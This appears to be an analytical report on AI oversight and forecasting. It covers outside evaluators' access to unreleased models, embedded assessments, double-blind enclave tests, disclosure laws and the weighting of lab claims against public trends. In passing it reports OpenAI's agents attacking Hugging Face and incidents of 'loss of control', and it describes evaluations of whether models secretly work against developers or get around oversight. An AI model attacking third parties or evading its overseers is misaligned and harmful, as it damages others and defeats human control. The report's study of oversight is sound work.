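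By spring 2026 METR could publish its findings, but on terms that gave the companies wide latitude. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal use across several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and that they could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several details that supported its main claims were removed without a flag. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

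The right to withdraw allows selective reporting of whole reviews. A company that disliked where the findings were heading could have left, and the remaining companies would have looked safer to readers than the full set.

METR has tried to make redactions easier to judge. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. For its review of the February Risk Report, METR had a version with five passages that the public version omits. Readers of either review at least know that someone outside the company has read the missing text.

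On 14 October 2026, METR proposed industry-wide terms under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would disclose redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That month METR also published a proposal for assessing the worst ways a developer's AI agents might misbehave. Its standard for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, is "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

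METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It pays its staff from other sources and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the labs' goodwill to see anything unreleased.

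Labs have a fair reason to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding a lab's training code would be a much more attractive target.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for independent external auditors or evaluators.

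The two companies have since kept the pledge to different degrees. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. Reuters reported that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted content.

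Those terms are much better than the ones METR had in the spring, and they appear to result from hard bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI behaviour, as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary, as do those of Anthropic's other evaluators.

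| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model design; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Early stage; less access than METR |
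| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's October proposal |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI picks the staff it can interview and can withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
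| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

The details about OpenAI come from Mother Jones, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI says its assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Critics say this is still less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that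 Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team without prior approval. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The accord is easier to fulfil because it doesn't mention employee-level access.

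The four assessments at OpenAI are meant to check whether its models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't, not to measure how capable the models are. An assessor with a checkpoint and the evaluation data could probably rerun a benchmark, but none of them has that job. Forecasters who hope that embedded evaluators will confirm OpenAI's unreleased scores will have to wait for a later phase. At Anthropic, METR has already reported on the pace of capability gains.

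Staff time also limits what an evaluator can find. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents, with six days on site. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The three investigators spent at most 18 person-days on site, compared with nearly 140 person-days for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks.

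The labs choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have closer ties to the labs than METR does. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and Faculty's parent, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie. Accenture is big enough that no single partner is likely to be vital to it, but the people running the joint business presumably care a good deal about keeping Anthropic happy.

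### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

Embedded evaluators need a lab to trust them with its secrets. Google DeepMind has tried a method that needs less trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions.

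Normally, either the evaluator has to share its questions or the lab has to share its model's weights. Questions sent to the lab's servers may end up in training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. A lab that hands over the weights risks losing its most valuable property.

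The pilot puts both in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature and the fingerprint before they send anything in. The company that runs the computer would need the chipmaker's help to read the data or fake the software.

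The test has seven steps:

1. The lab prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise with.
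5. Both upload the real model, questions and code. Either side can black out the secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reads the other's code. A program certifies that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

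AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with safety prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined makes the software that managed the exchange.

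Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because some proprietary components would have been too much work to replace, but it accepted the set-up anyway. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that they get the same fingerprint, because the build uses private keys. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that signs and verifies the report on what the enclave is running. This is far from the arm's-length arrangement the method is designed for.

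Model size is another obstacle. The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips linked together, which Trask and colleagues want to try next. They expect computing overhead to be below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

With those problems solved, a lab could let an outsider run a secret benchmark on an unreleased model without handing over the weights. The lab would find it much harder to inflate the score by training on the questions. But it would still choose the checkpoint, and the evaluator, unable to see the weights, would have to trust the lab that they belong to the model it named. If the enclave published a fingerprint of the weights, and a later test of the released model produced the same one, everyone would know that the early score belonged to the model customers got.

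### Proofs that anyone can check

Outside reviewers can check a few results without access to the model. For example, if a lab publishes a proof its model wrote, a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the model.

A computer can do much of the work of checking a proof written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, since a slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one, and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions.

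In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Some come with machine-checked proofs, and a forecaster should count those separately. With those, the only serious doubt is whether the formal statements correctly express the claims. The rest are unrefereed papers, in which a long argument can look convincing despite a fatal gap.

Specialists can't read hundreds of papers quickly, but forecasters could learn a lot from a sample. If experts checked 50 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts and found no serious errors, forecasters could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the unformalised manuscripts have serious errors. The sample has to be random because mathematicians will naturally read the most exciting papers first, and those may have more or fewer errors than the rest.

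The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which involved an unreleased Claude model, has to pass the same kind of check. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Lean's shared library already contains a formal statement of it, so a complete machine-checked proof would leave little room for dispute about what had been proved. Without one, specialists have to check the argument closely, which can take months or years for a problem this famous.

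A verified proof shows only that a model succeeded once, not how often it succeeds, because readers don't see the failed attempts. Even if all 722 manuscripts from OpenAI's model are correct, readers can't tell from them whether it tried 1,000 problems and solved 72%, or tried 50,000 and solved 1.4%.

Automatic checking makes this worse, since a lab can run a model on the same problem hundreds of times and keep whichever attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts.

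| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem per attempt will probably solve it if the lab runs 1,000 attempts, but a customer who asks once will almost certainly get nothing useful. A valid proof counts however many attempts it took, so it can settle a question about whether any AI will prove a theorem by a certain date. It is much weaker evidence of what most people will be able to do with the model.

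A proof also doesn't show who wrote it, so readers have to rely on the lab to say how much people helped, how much computing power the work took and which model did it.

Labs could report a success rate, instead of only successes, by fixing the list of problems in advance. They would give the list to an outsider, state how many attempts and how much computing power each problem would get, and publish every outcome, including failures. They could do this without giving outsiders access to the model.

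### What the law requires

Governments can demand information that labs would not volunteer. So far they have mostly asked how labs manage the risks of internal models, and much of what they receive stays confidential.

| Law or code | What it requires about internal use | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers internal use; summaries of the company's risk assessments every quarter; reports of critical safety incidents | State regulators, including the Office of Emergency Services | The framework |
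| New York's RAISE Act | A framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use; quarterly summaries | State regulators | Not the quarterly summaries |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A framework; a report on each model that includes its use in developing other models; reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No set information about internal use |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The frameworks must also describe how developers review risk before using a model extensively inside the company. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same wording on models that get around oversight.

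The quarterly summaries come closest to what forecasters want, but they cover risk, and neither law requires companies to disclose benchmark scores or the date a model finished training. Charnock and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October 2026, so a quarterly summary could easily describe a model that the company had already replaced.

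The incident rules set shorter deadlines. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. Regulators might first learn of an unreleased model from such a report, but only after something had gone wrong.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a company's model report has to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. The company writes the report when it is about to put a model on the European market, so a model it does not plan to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may get no report of its own.

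California can fine an AI company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The law largely holds each company to promises it wrote itself, and vague promises are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

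Lawsuits and investigations may reveal more than routine reporting does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest the accusation, but court filings are usually public, unlike the quarterly summaries. The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of the leading labs.

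### A proposal for regular disclosure

Charnock and colleagues wrote their 2026 proposal to fill the gap these laws leave. It lists questions for companies to answer about their internal models in four areas: capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. A company would report whenever its use of these models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted reviewers would get the sensitive details.

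Answers to several of the questions would help forecasters directly. Companies would publish their internal models' scores on a few public benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench Pro, and say whether each model belongs to the same family as a public one. They would also state what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones. A rise in that share could be an early sign that a lab was getting more out of its unreleased models.

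The proposal addresses the labs' main objections. A company that wants to keep a new model secret from rivals could tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. It could report its shares of computing power as rough or adjusted figures. Charnock and colleagues concede that some figures could still speed up the race between labs, because a company that sees a rival moving computing power into research may do the same. They would have the company share those figures only with its reviewers and regulators.

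For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- broadly how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the second is about capability, and a company could answer it with a phrase such as "somewhat more capable", which is how Anthropic described Model 2. The short list doesn't include the benchmark scores. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal models a company was running, how long each had been in use and the time horizons of their tasks, but left those questions out as less urgent. That is a reasonable choice for judging safety, but a forecaster needs the length of use to calculate the release lag.

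Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can test what it reports. They think the temptation is weak, because a written record could embarrass the company later. That might deter an outright lie, but it would do less to prevent careful wording, such as the vague public version of Anthropic's August estimate. METR noticed the vagueness because it also had the private version, so the quarterly summaries would be more useful if a reviewer with similar access read them too.

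## How to combine internal and public results in a forecast

Even if a lab answered every question Charnock and colleagues propose, forecasters would still have two estimates for the same model, one from the lab's own tests and one from the public trend. To combine them, a forecaster has to estimate how wrong each is likely to be, and past forecasts are the best evidence for that.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

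Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
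|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert's solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast had a root-mean-square error of about 12 points. Individual forecasters also judged their own uncertainty fairly well on the five benchmarks, where about 81% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. Only 58% did for AI companies' revenue, which was nearly twice the median forecast. All five benchmark results depend on the same few models from the same year, so they are weaker evidence than five separate successes would be.

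The worst miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents predicted a low score because they thought labs would avoid reporting a high one, which might draw scrutiny to their models' hacking ability. Others judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) also acknowledges that the organisers told respondents the best score was 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured o1 at 45%. If respondents had expected the same improvement in log-odds from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, so the outdated starting point may explain nearly half of the miss.

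On SWE-bench Verified, a starting point that was too high probably pushed forecasts up. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from that figure. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. The best score they accepted that December was 62%. The forecast of 88% was a gain of about 1.06 in log-odds over 71.7%, and the same gain from 62% gives 83%, close to the outcome. The match is partly luck, since some respondents answered before the announcement or reasoned from 55%. The forecast was also only about three months early, as Mythos Preview scored 93.9% the following April.

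Some people made forecasts before OpenAI announced o3's internal results, and others made them after. On FrontierMath, where OpenAI's claim raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the earlier group's median was around 30 points below the eventual outcome and the later group's was around 10 points above it, according to Epoch AI. The internal result made forecasts much more accurate, but people overreacted, and the median rose about 40 points when 30 would have been right. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with o3.

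Earlier and broader panels mostly expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records in prediction. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%. The experts put the chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Labs reached that milestone with models the public couldn't use, so someone who looked only at public models would have been wrong even a week before the result.

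Individual forecasters in the tournament also did worse than a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute notes that such rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that, unlike AI benchmark scores, change slowly.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five of 15 problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about one time in six, so GPT-5.2 may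 have been lucky, but the question will resolve at 33% or higher either way.

Forecasters who expect fast progress have made the opposite mistake of predicting too much. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a question where he had predicted more progress than occurred. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that AI's effect on software research was behind the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of that effect in early 2025.

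Adding a few points to every forecast to make up for past pessimism would be a mistake, because the right correction depends on who made the forecast and when. Many forecasters have already adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than it had expected nine months earlier.

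### Reading the resolution criteria

Suppose a forecast question is whether a publicly available model will score at least 63% on a certain benchmark by 31 December. The question writer chose 63% because it is the average score of human experts. The criteria require an independent test in a standard harness with one attempt per problem. On 1 October, a lab announces that a model it has not released scored 80%.

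Under these criteria, the lab's claim is only evidence about a test that hasn't happened, though the question would already have resolved yes if the criteria accepted the claim. Real questions vary in the same way. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people predict when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the first weakly general AI system. An unreleased model could apparently satisfy that wording. They also predicted the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 31 August 2026, which a model could affect only if Artificial Analysis had scored it.

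Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that company employees should find it fairly easy to tell whether AI has automated AI research. Outsiders, who rely on public evidence, could take longer if labs don't quickly release their most powerful models. A forecaster can be right about an event inside a lab and still score badly if the deadline passes before public evidence appears.

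Events can also make a question's resolution criteria hard to apply. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would rate a model as High risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its rating system that April, and Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. By the time Epoch AI reviewed the survey, the question had resolved yes. The final RE-Bench score came from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 95% chance of happening might reasonably forecast 90% to allow for such problems.

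### Forecasting from public results

Before combining the public trend with the lab's claim, a forecaster has to convert both into estimates of the same quantity, which in this example is the score the unreleased model would get in the independent test.

Suppose the best public model scores 48% and the best public score has been rising by four points a month. Extending that trend for three months gives 60%. The forecaster has no public reason to expect this lab's next model to be better or worse than the trend, so the public estimate for that model is 60%. Extending the trend in log-odds is better when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

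The estimate also needs a standard deviation, and 10 points is reasonable. The median forecast in the 2025 survey missed by about 12 points, but those forecasts were for about a year ahead and this one is for only three months ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve, the public estimate alone gives the model a 38% chance of scoring 63% or more.

If several people are forecasting the same question, they should each make an estimate separately and then take the median, since the median did much better than individuals in the 2022 tournament.

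### Correcting and weighting the lab's claim

The lab's 80% is an estimate of the same score, but it probably needs a downward correction because the lab chose the test conditions and may have published its best result. The o3 case gives a rough idea of how large the correction should be. OpenAI reported about 25% on FrontierMath, about six points above the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of o3, which is about 18.7%. Differences in test sets complicate that comparison. A six-point correction is also reasonable for a score of 80%, since the same shift in log-odds would lower it to 73%. Subtracting six points gives a corrected claim of 74%.

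The right correction for this lab could easily be more or less than six points. Epoch AI's first test of the released o3 gave only about 10%, which would imply a correction of 15 points. But these cases are famous because the gaps were large, so the typical gap may be smaller. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the model's true score would be between 66% and 82% about two-thirds of the time. The top of that range is above the lab's figure because labs sometimes understate their results, as METR found with Anthropic's public August report.

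The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. More precise estimates then count for more:

combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ is the public estimate, x₂ is the corrected claim, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

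1. The public estimate is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so its weight is 1/100, or 0.0100.
2. The corrected claim is 74 with a standard deviation of 8, so its weight is 1/64, or 0.0156.
3. The combined estimate is (60 × 0.0100 + 74 × 0.0156) / 0.0256, or 68.5.
4. The combined standard deviation is 1 / √0.0256, or 6.2.

The forecast gives the lab's claim 61% of the weight and the public trend 39%. This raises the estimated chance that the model scores at least 63% in the independent test from 38% to about 81%.

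The formula doesn't check whether the two estimates are compatible. It would give a standard deviation of 6.2 even if they were 40 points apart. Here they differ by 14 points, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(100 + 64), or about 13, so the gap is not surprising. A gap of more than about 26 points would suggest that one estimate is badly wrong. The forecaster should then look for the reason, such as a different version of the test or a much more powerful harness, instead of averaging the two.

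Time horizons grow by doubling, so they need a different scale. Forecasting AI Futures converted Mythos Preview's jump on the capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, that gives 87 hours. The public trend of one doubling every four months would have given half a doubling, or 17 hours, in the two months between the models.

Suppose the standard deviation is half a doubling for the trend and one doubling for the converted index score. Weighting the two estimates accordingly gives 0.97 doublings, or about 24 hours. METR's measurement of 16 hours or more is compatible with all three figures, so we can't tell from it which was closest.

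### Allowing for release

The model will probably score high enough, but the question resolves yes only if the lab also releases it and an independent tester publishes a score by 31 December. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the lab releases the model early enough for testing and a 70% chance that a tester then publishes in time. The chance of both is 49%, or about 50%. With the chance of a high enough score rounded to 80%, the chance that this model settles the question is:

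0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

A rival's model could also resolve the question yes. If that has an independent 15% chance of happening, the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.15) = 49%

With the same release figures but no lab claim, the forecast would have been 31%. The lab's announced score, 17 points above the threshold, raises it by 18 percentage points, but only to 49%.

The release probability has to assume that the model scores at least 63%. Labs held back Mythos Preview and reportedly GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so a very capable model may be less likely to come out quickly than an ordinary one. The rival's chance of success may also depend on the first lab's. The total is 40% if the rival succeeds only when the first lab does, and 55% if the two never succeed together.

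In this example, the chance of timely release affects the forecast more than the exact score does. Changing the expected bias in the lab's claim from 6 points to zero raises the total probability to 54%, and changing it to 12 lowers the total to 41%. Changing the chance of timely release from 50% to 30% lowers the total to 35%, and changing it to 70% raises the total to 63%. A forecaster should therefore use an extra hour to find out when the lab plans to launch the model. The size of the bias would matter much more if the threshold were 74%, which is the lab's claim after correcting for bias.

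FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, estimated when OpenAI would release a model that leads on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks. It gave a 9% chance by the end of 2026 and 46% by the end of 2027. OpenAI had an internal model, in training since August, that already did much better than GPT-6 Astra on an engineering benchmark, which favoured an early date. But OpenAI had recently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic said it was holding back stronger models of its own. Anthropic could release one and end OpenAI's lead before the four weeks were up.

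Rivals' unreleased models lower the probability of the event in the FutureSearch question because OpenAI has to stay ahead for it to happen, whereas a rival's model raises the probability in the worked example, which accepts any company's model.

### Silence as evidence

Labs often publish nothing about a model, and a forecaster can learn from that too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has a model that meets some threshold. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the lab would have announced it by now. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that the lab would have announced a success by mistake, for example because of a lucky run. When the lab has announced nothing:

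chance of success after silence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the starting probability of a success, a is the chance that the lab would announce a real success, and f is the chance that it would mistakenly claim one. With p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the probability of a success when the lab has announced nothing is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95), or 17%. If the lab would announce only 40% of its successes, the probability is 39%.

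| Chance that the lab would announce a success | Probability after silence | Probability after a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |

A forecaster who would raise the estimate a lot after an announcement also has to lower it when the lab announces nothing. Silence from a lab that rarely publishes anything about its unreleased models, such as Google DeepMind, should barely change the estimate. Anthropic publishes much more, so its silence on a public benchmark should lower the estimate more.

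Silence is also weak evidence until it has lasted long enough. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview 42 days after staff began using the model. Two weeks after a model's first internal use, perhaps only a quarter of the eventual announcements would have appeared. The chance of an announcement by then would be 20% instead of 80%, and the chance of a mistaken one about 1%. Silence at that point would lower the probability only from 50% to 45%.

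When a lab doesn't publish a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, that can raise the probability that the model scored high. Suppose a lab would publish a low score on a hacking test 90% of the time but a high score only 50% of the time. If a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that the score was high, that chance rises to 83% when the lab publishes nothing. But forecasters shouldn't assume that labs behave this way without checking their record. Many respondents to the 2025 survey thought labs wouldn't report Cybench scores, but the labs did. Epoch AI thinks a similar assumption may have contributed slightly to the low forecasts of OpenAI's biological risk rating.

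A missing score is weaker evidence when the lab explains why it left the score out, as Anthropic did with MMMU-Pro in the Mythos Preview card. A forecaster who believes the explanation learns little about the score from its absence.

The 15% chance for the rival in the worked example could come from the same calculation. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of already having a good enough model and would announce 40% of its successes. If it has been silent, that chance falls to 39%. If there is a 40% chance that the rival would release such a model and a tester would publish a score in time, the chance that it settles the question is about 15%.

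### Measured inputs and judgements

The public trend and its standard deviation are the best-supported inputs in the example, because the trend comes from published scores and the 2025 survey shows how large forecasting errors have been. The six-point correction comes from one comparison of one model on one benchmark, and choosing it over the 15-point figure is a judgement. The standard deviation of 8, the release probability, the rival's chance, the chance that a lab would announce a success and the chance of a mistaken claim are also judgements. Dated cases of release lag help in estimating the release probability, but they are too few and too different to give a reliable frequency.

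The arithmetic is still useful because it shows where people disagree. The next table compares the example with three alternatives, each meant to fit one of the main views on unreleased models. Nobody in that debate has published such figures, so the alternatives are guesses at what each view implies. Each ± is one standard deviation.

| | Worked example | Start from internal models | Rely on results outsiders can check | Trust the public trend |
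|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimate | 60 ± 10 | 60 ± 10 | 60 ± 10 | 60 ± 6 |
| Bias in the lab's claim | 6 ± 8 | 2 ± 6 | 12 ± 15 | 6 ± 8 |
| Combined estimate | 68.5 | 73 | 62 | 65 |
| Chance that the model meets the threshold | 80% | 98% | 47% | 66% |
| Chance of release and testing in time | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that this lab's model settles the question | 40% | 39% | 24% | 40% |
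| Total, with a 15% chance for a rival | 49% | 48% | 35% | 49% |

Mowshowitz and Wildeford would correct the lab's claim only slightly. The table also gives their view a lower chance of release, because people who stress the importance of internal models often expect labs to hold them back longer, as Delaney and Acharya do. Naam would make a larger correction and be less sure of its size. Shlegeris thinks insiders' knowledge is only a few months ahead of that of well-informed outsiders, which suggests a smaller standard deviation for the public trend. He also thinks competition pushes labs to release models quickly.

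The three views put the model's chance of meeting the threshold anywhere from 47% to 98%, but their totals for the public question range only from 35% to 49%. This is partly because of the release figures chosen here. A strong model that a lab will probably hold back leads to about the same public forecast as a weaker model that the lab would release. The views would differ far more on a question about what a lab can do internally.

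Someone like Marcus, who thinks companies gain from looking impressive, should expect a lab to announce most of its successes, and so should treat silence as strong evidence that it had no success to announce. Someone who thinks labs hide their best models should treat silence as very weak evidence of that.

### When several claims share one source

The weighting formula assumes that the estimates have independent errors. If two reports repeat the same lab's figure, counting both makes the forecast look more certain than it is. In the worked example, a forecaster who read the 80% claim in three articles and counted each as a separate estimate would get a combined score of 71.5 with a standard deviation of 4.2. They would then put the model's chance of reaching 63% at 98% instead of 81%.

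It is easy to count the same evidence more than once with the news that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the finding significant despite its limitations, and Brinsa, Mowshowitz and the news agencies all covered it within a week. They all drew on one assessment by METR, which used Anthropic's data. The published estimates of 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 also come from Anthropic's figures. Their agreement is some reassurance about the calculations, but an error in Anthropic's index could affect at least the first two.

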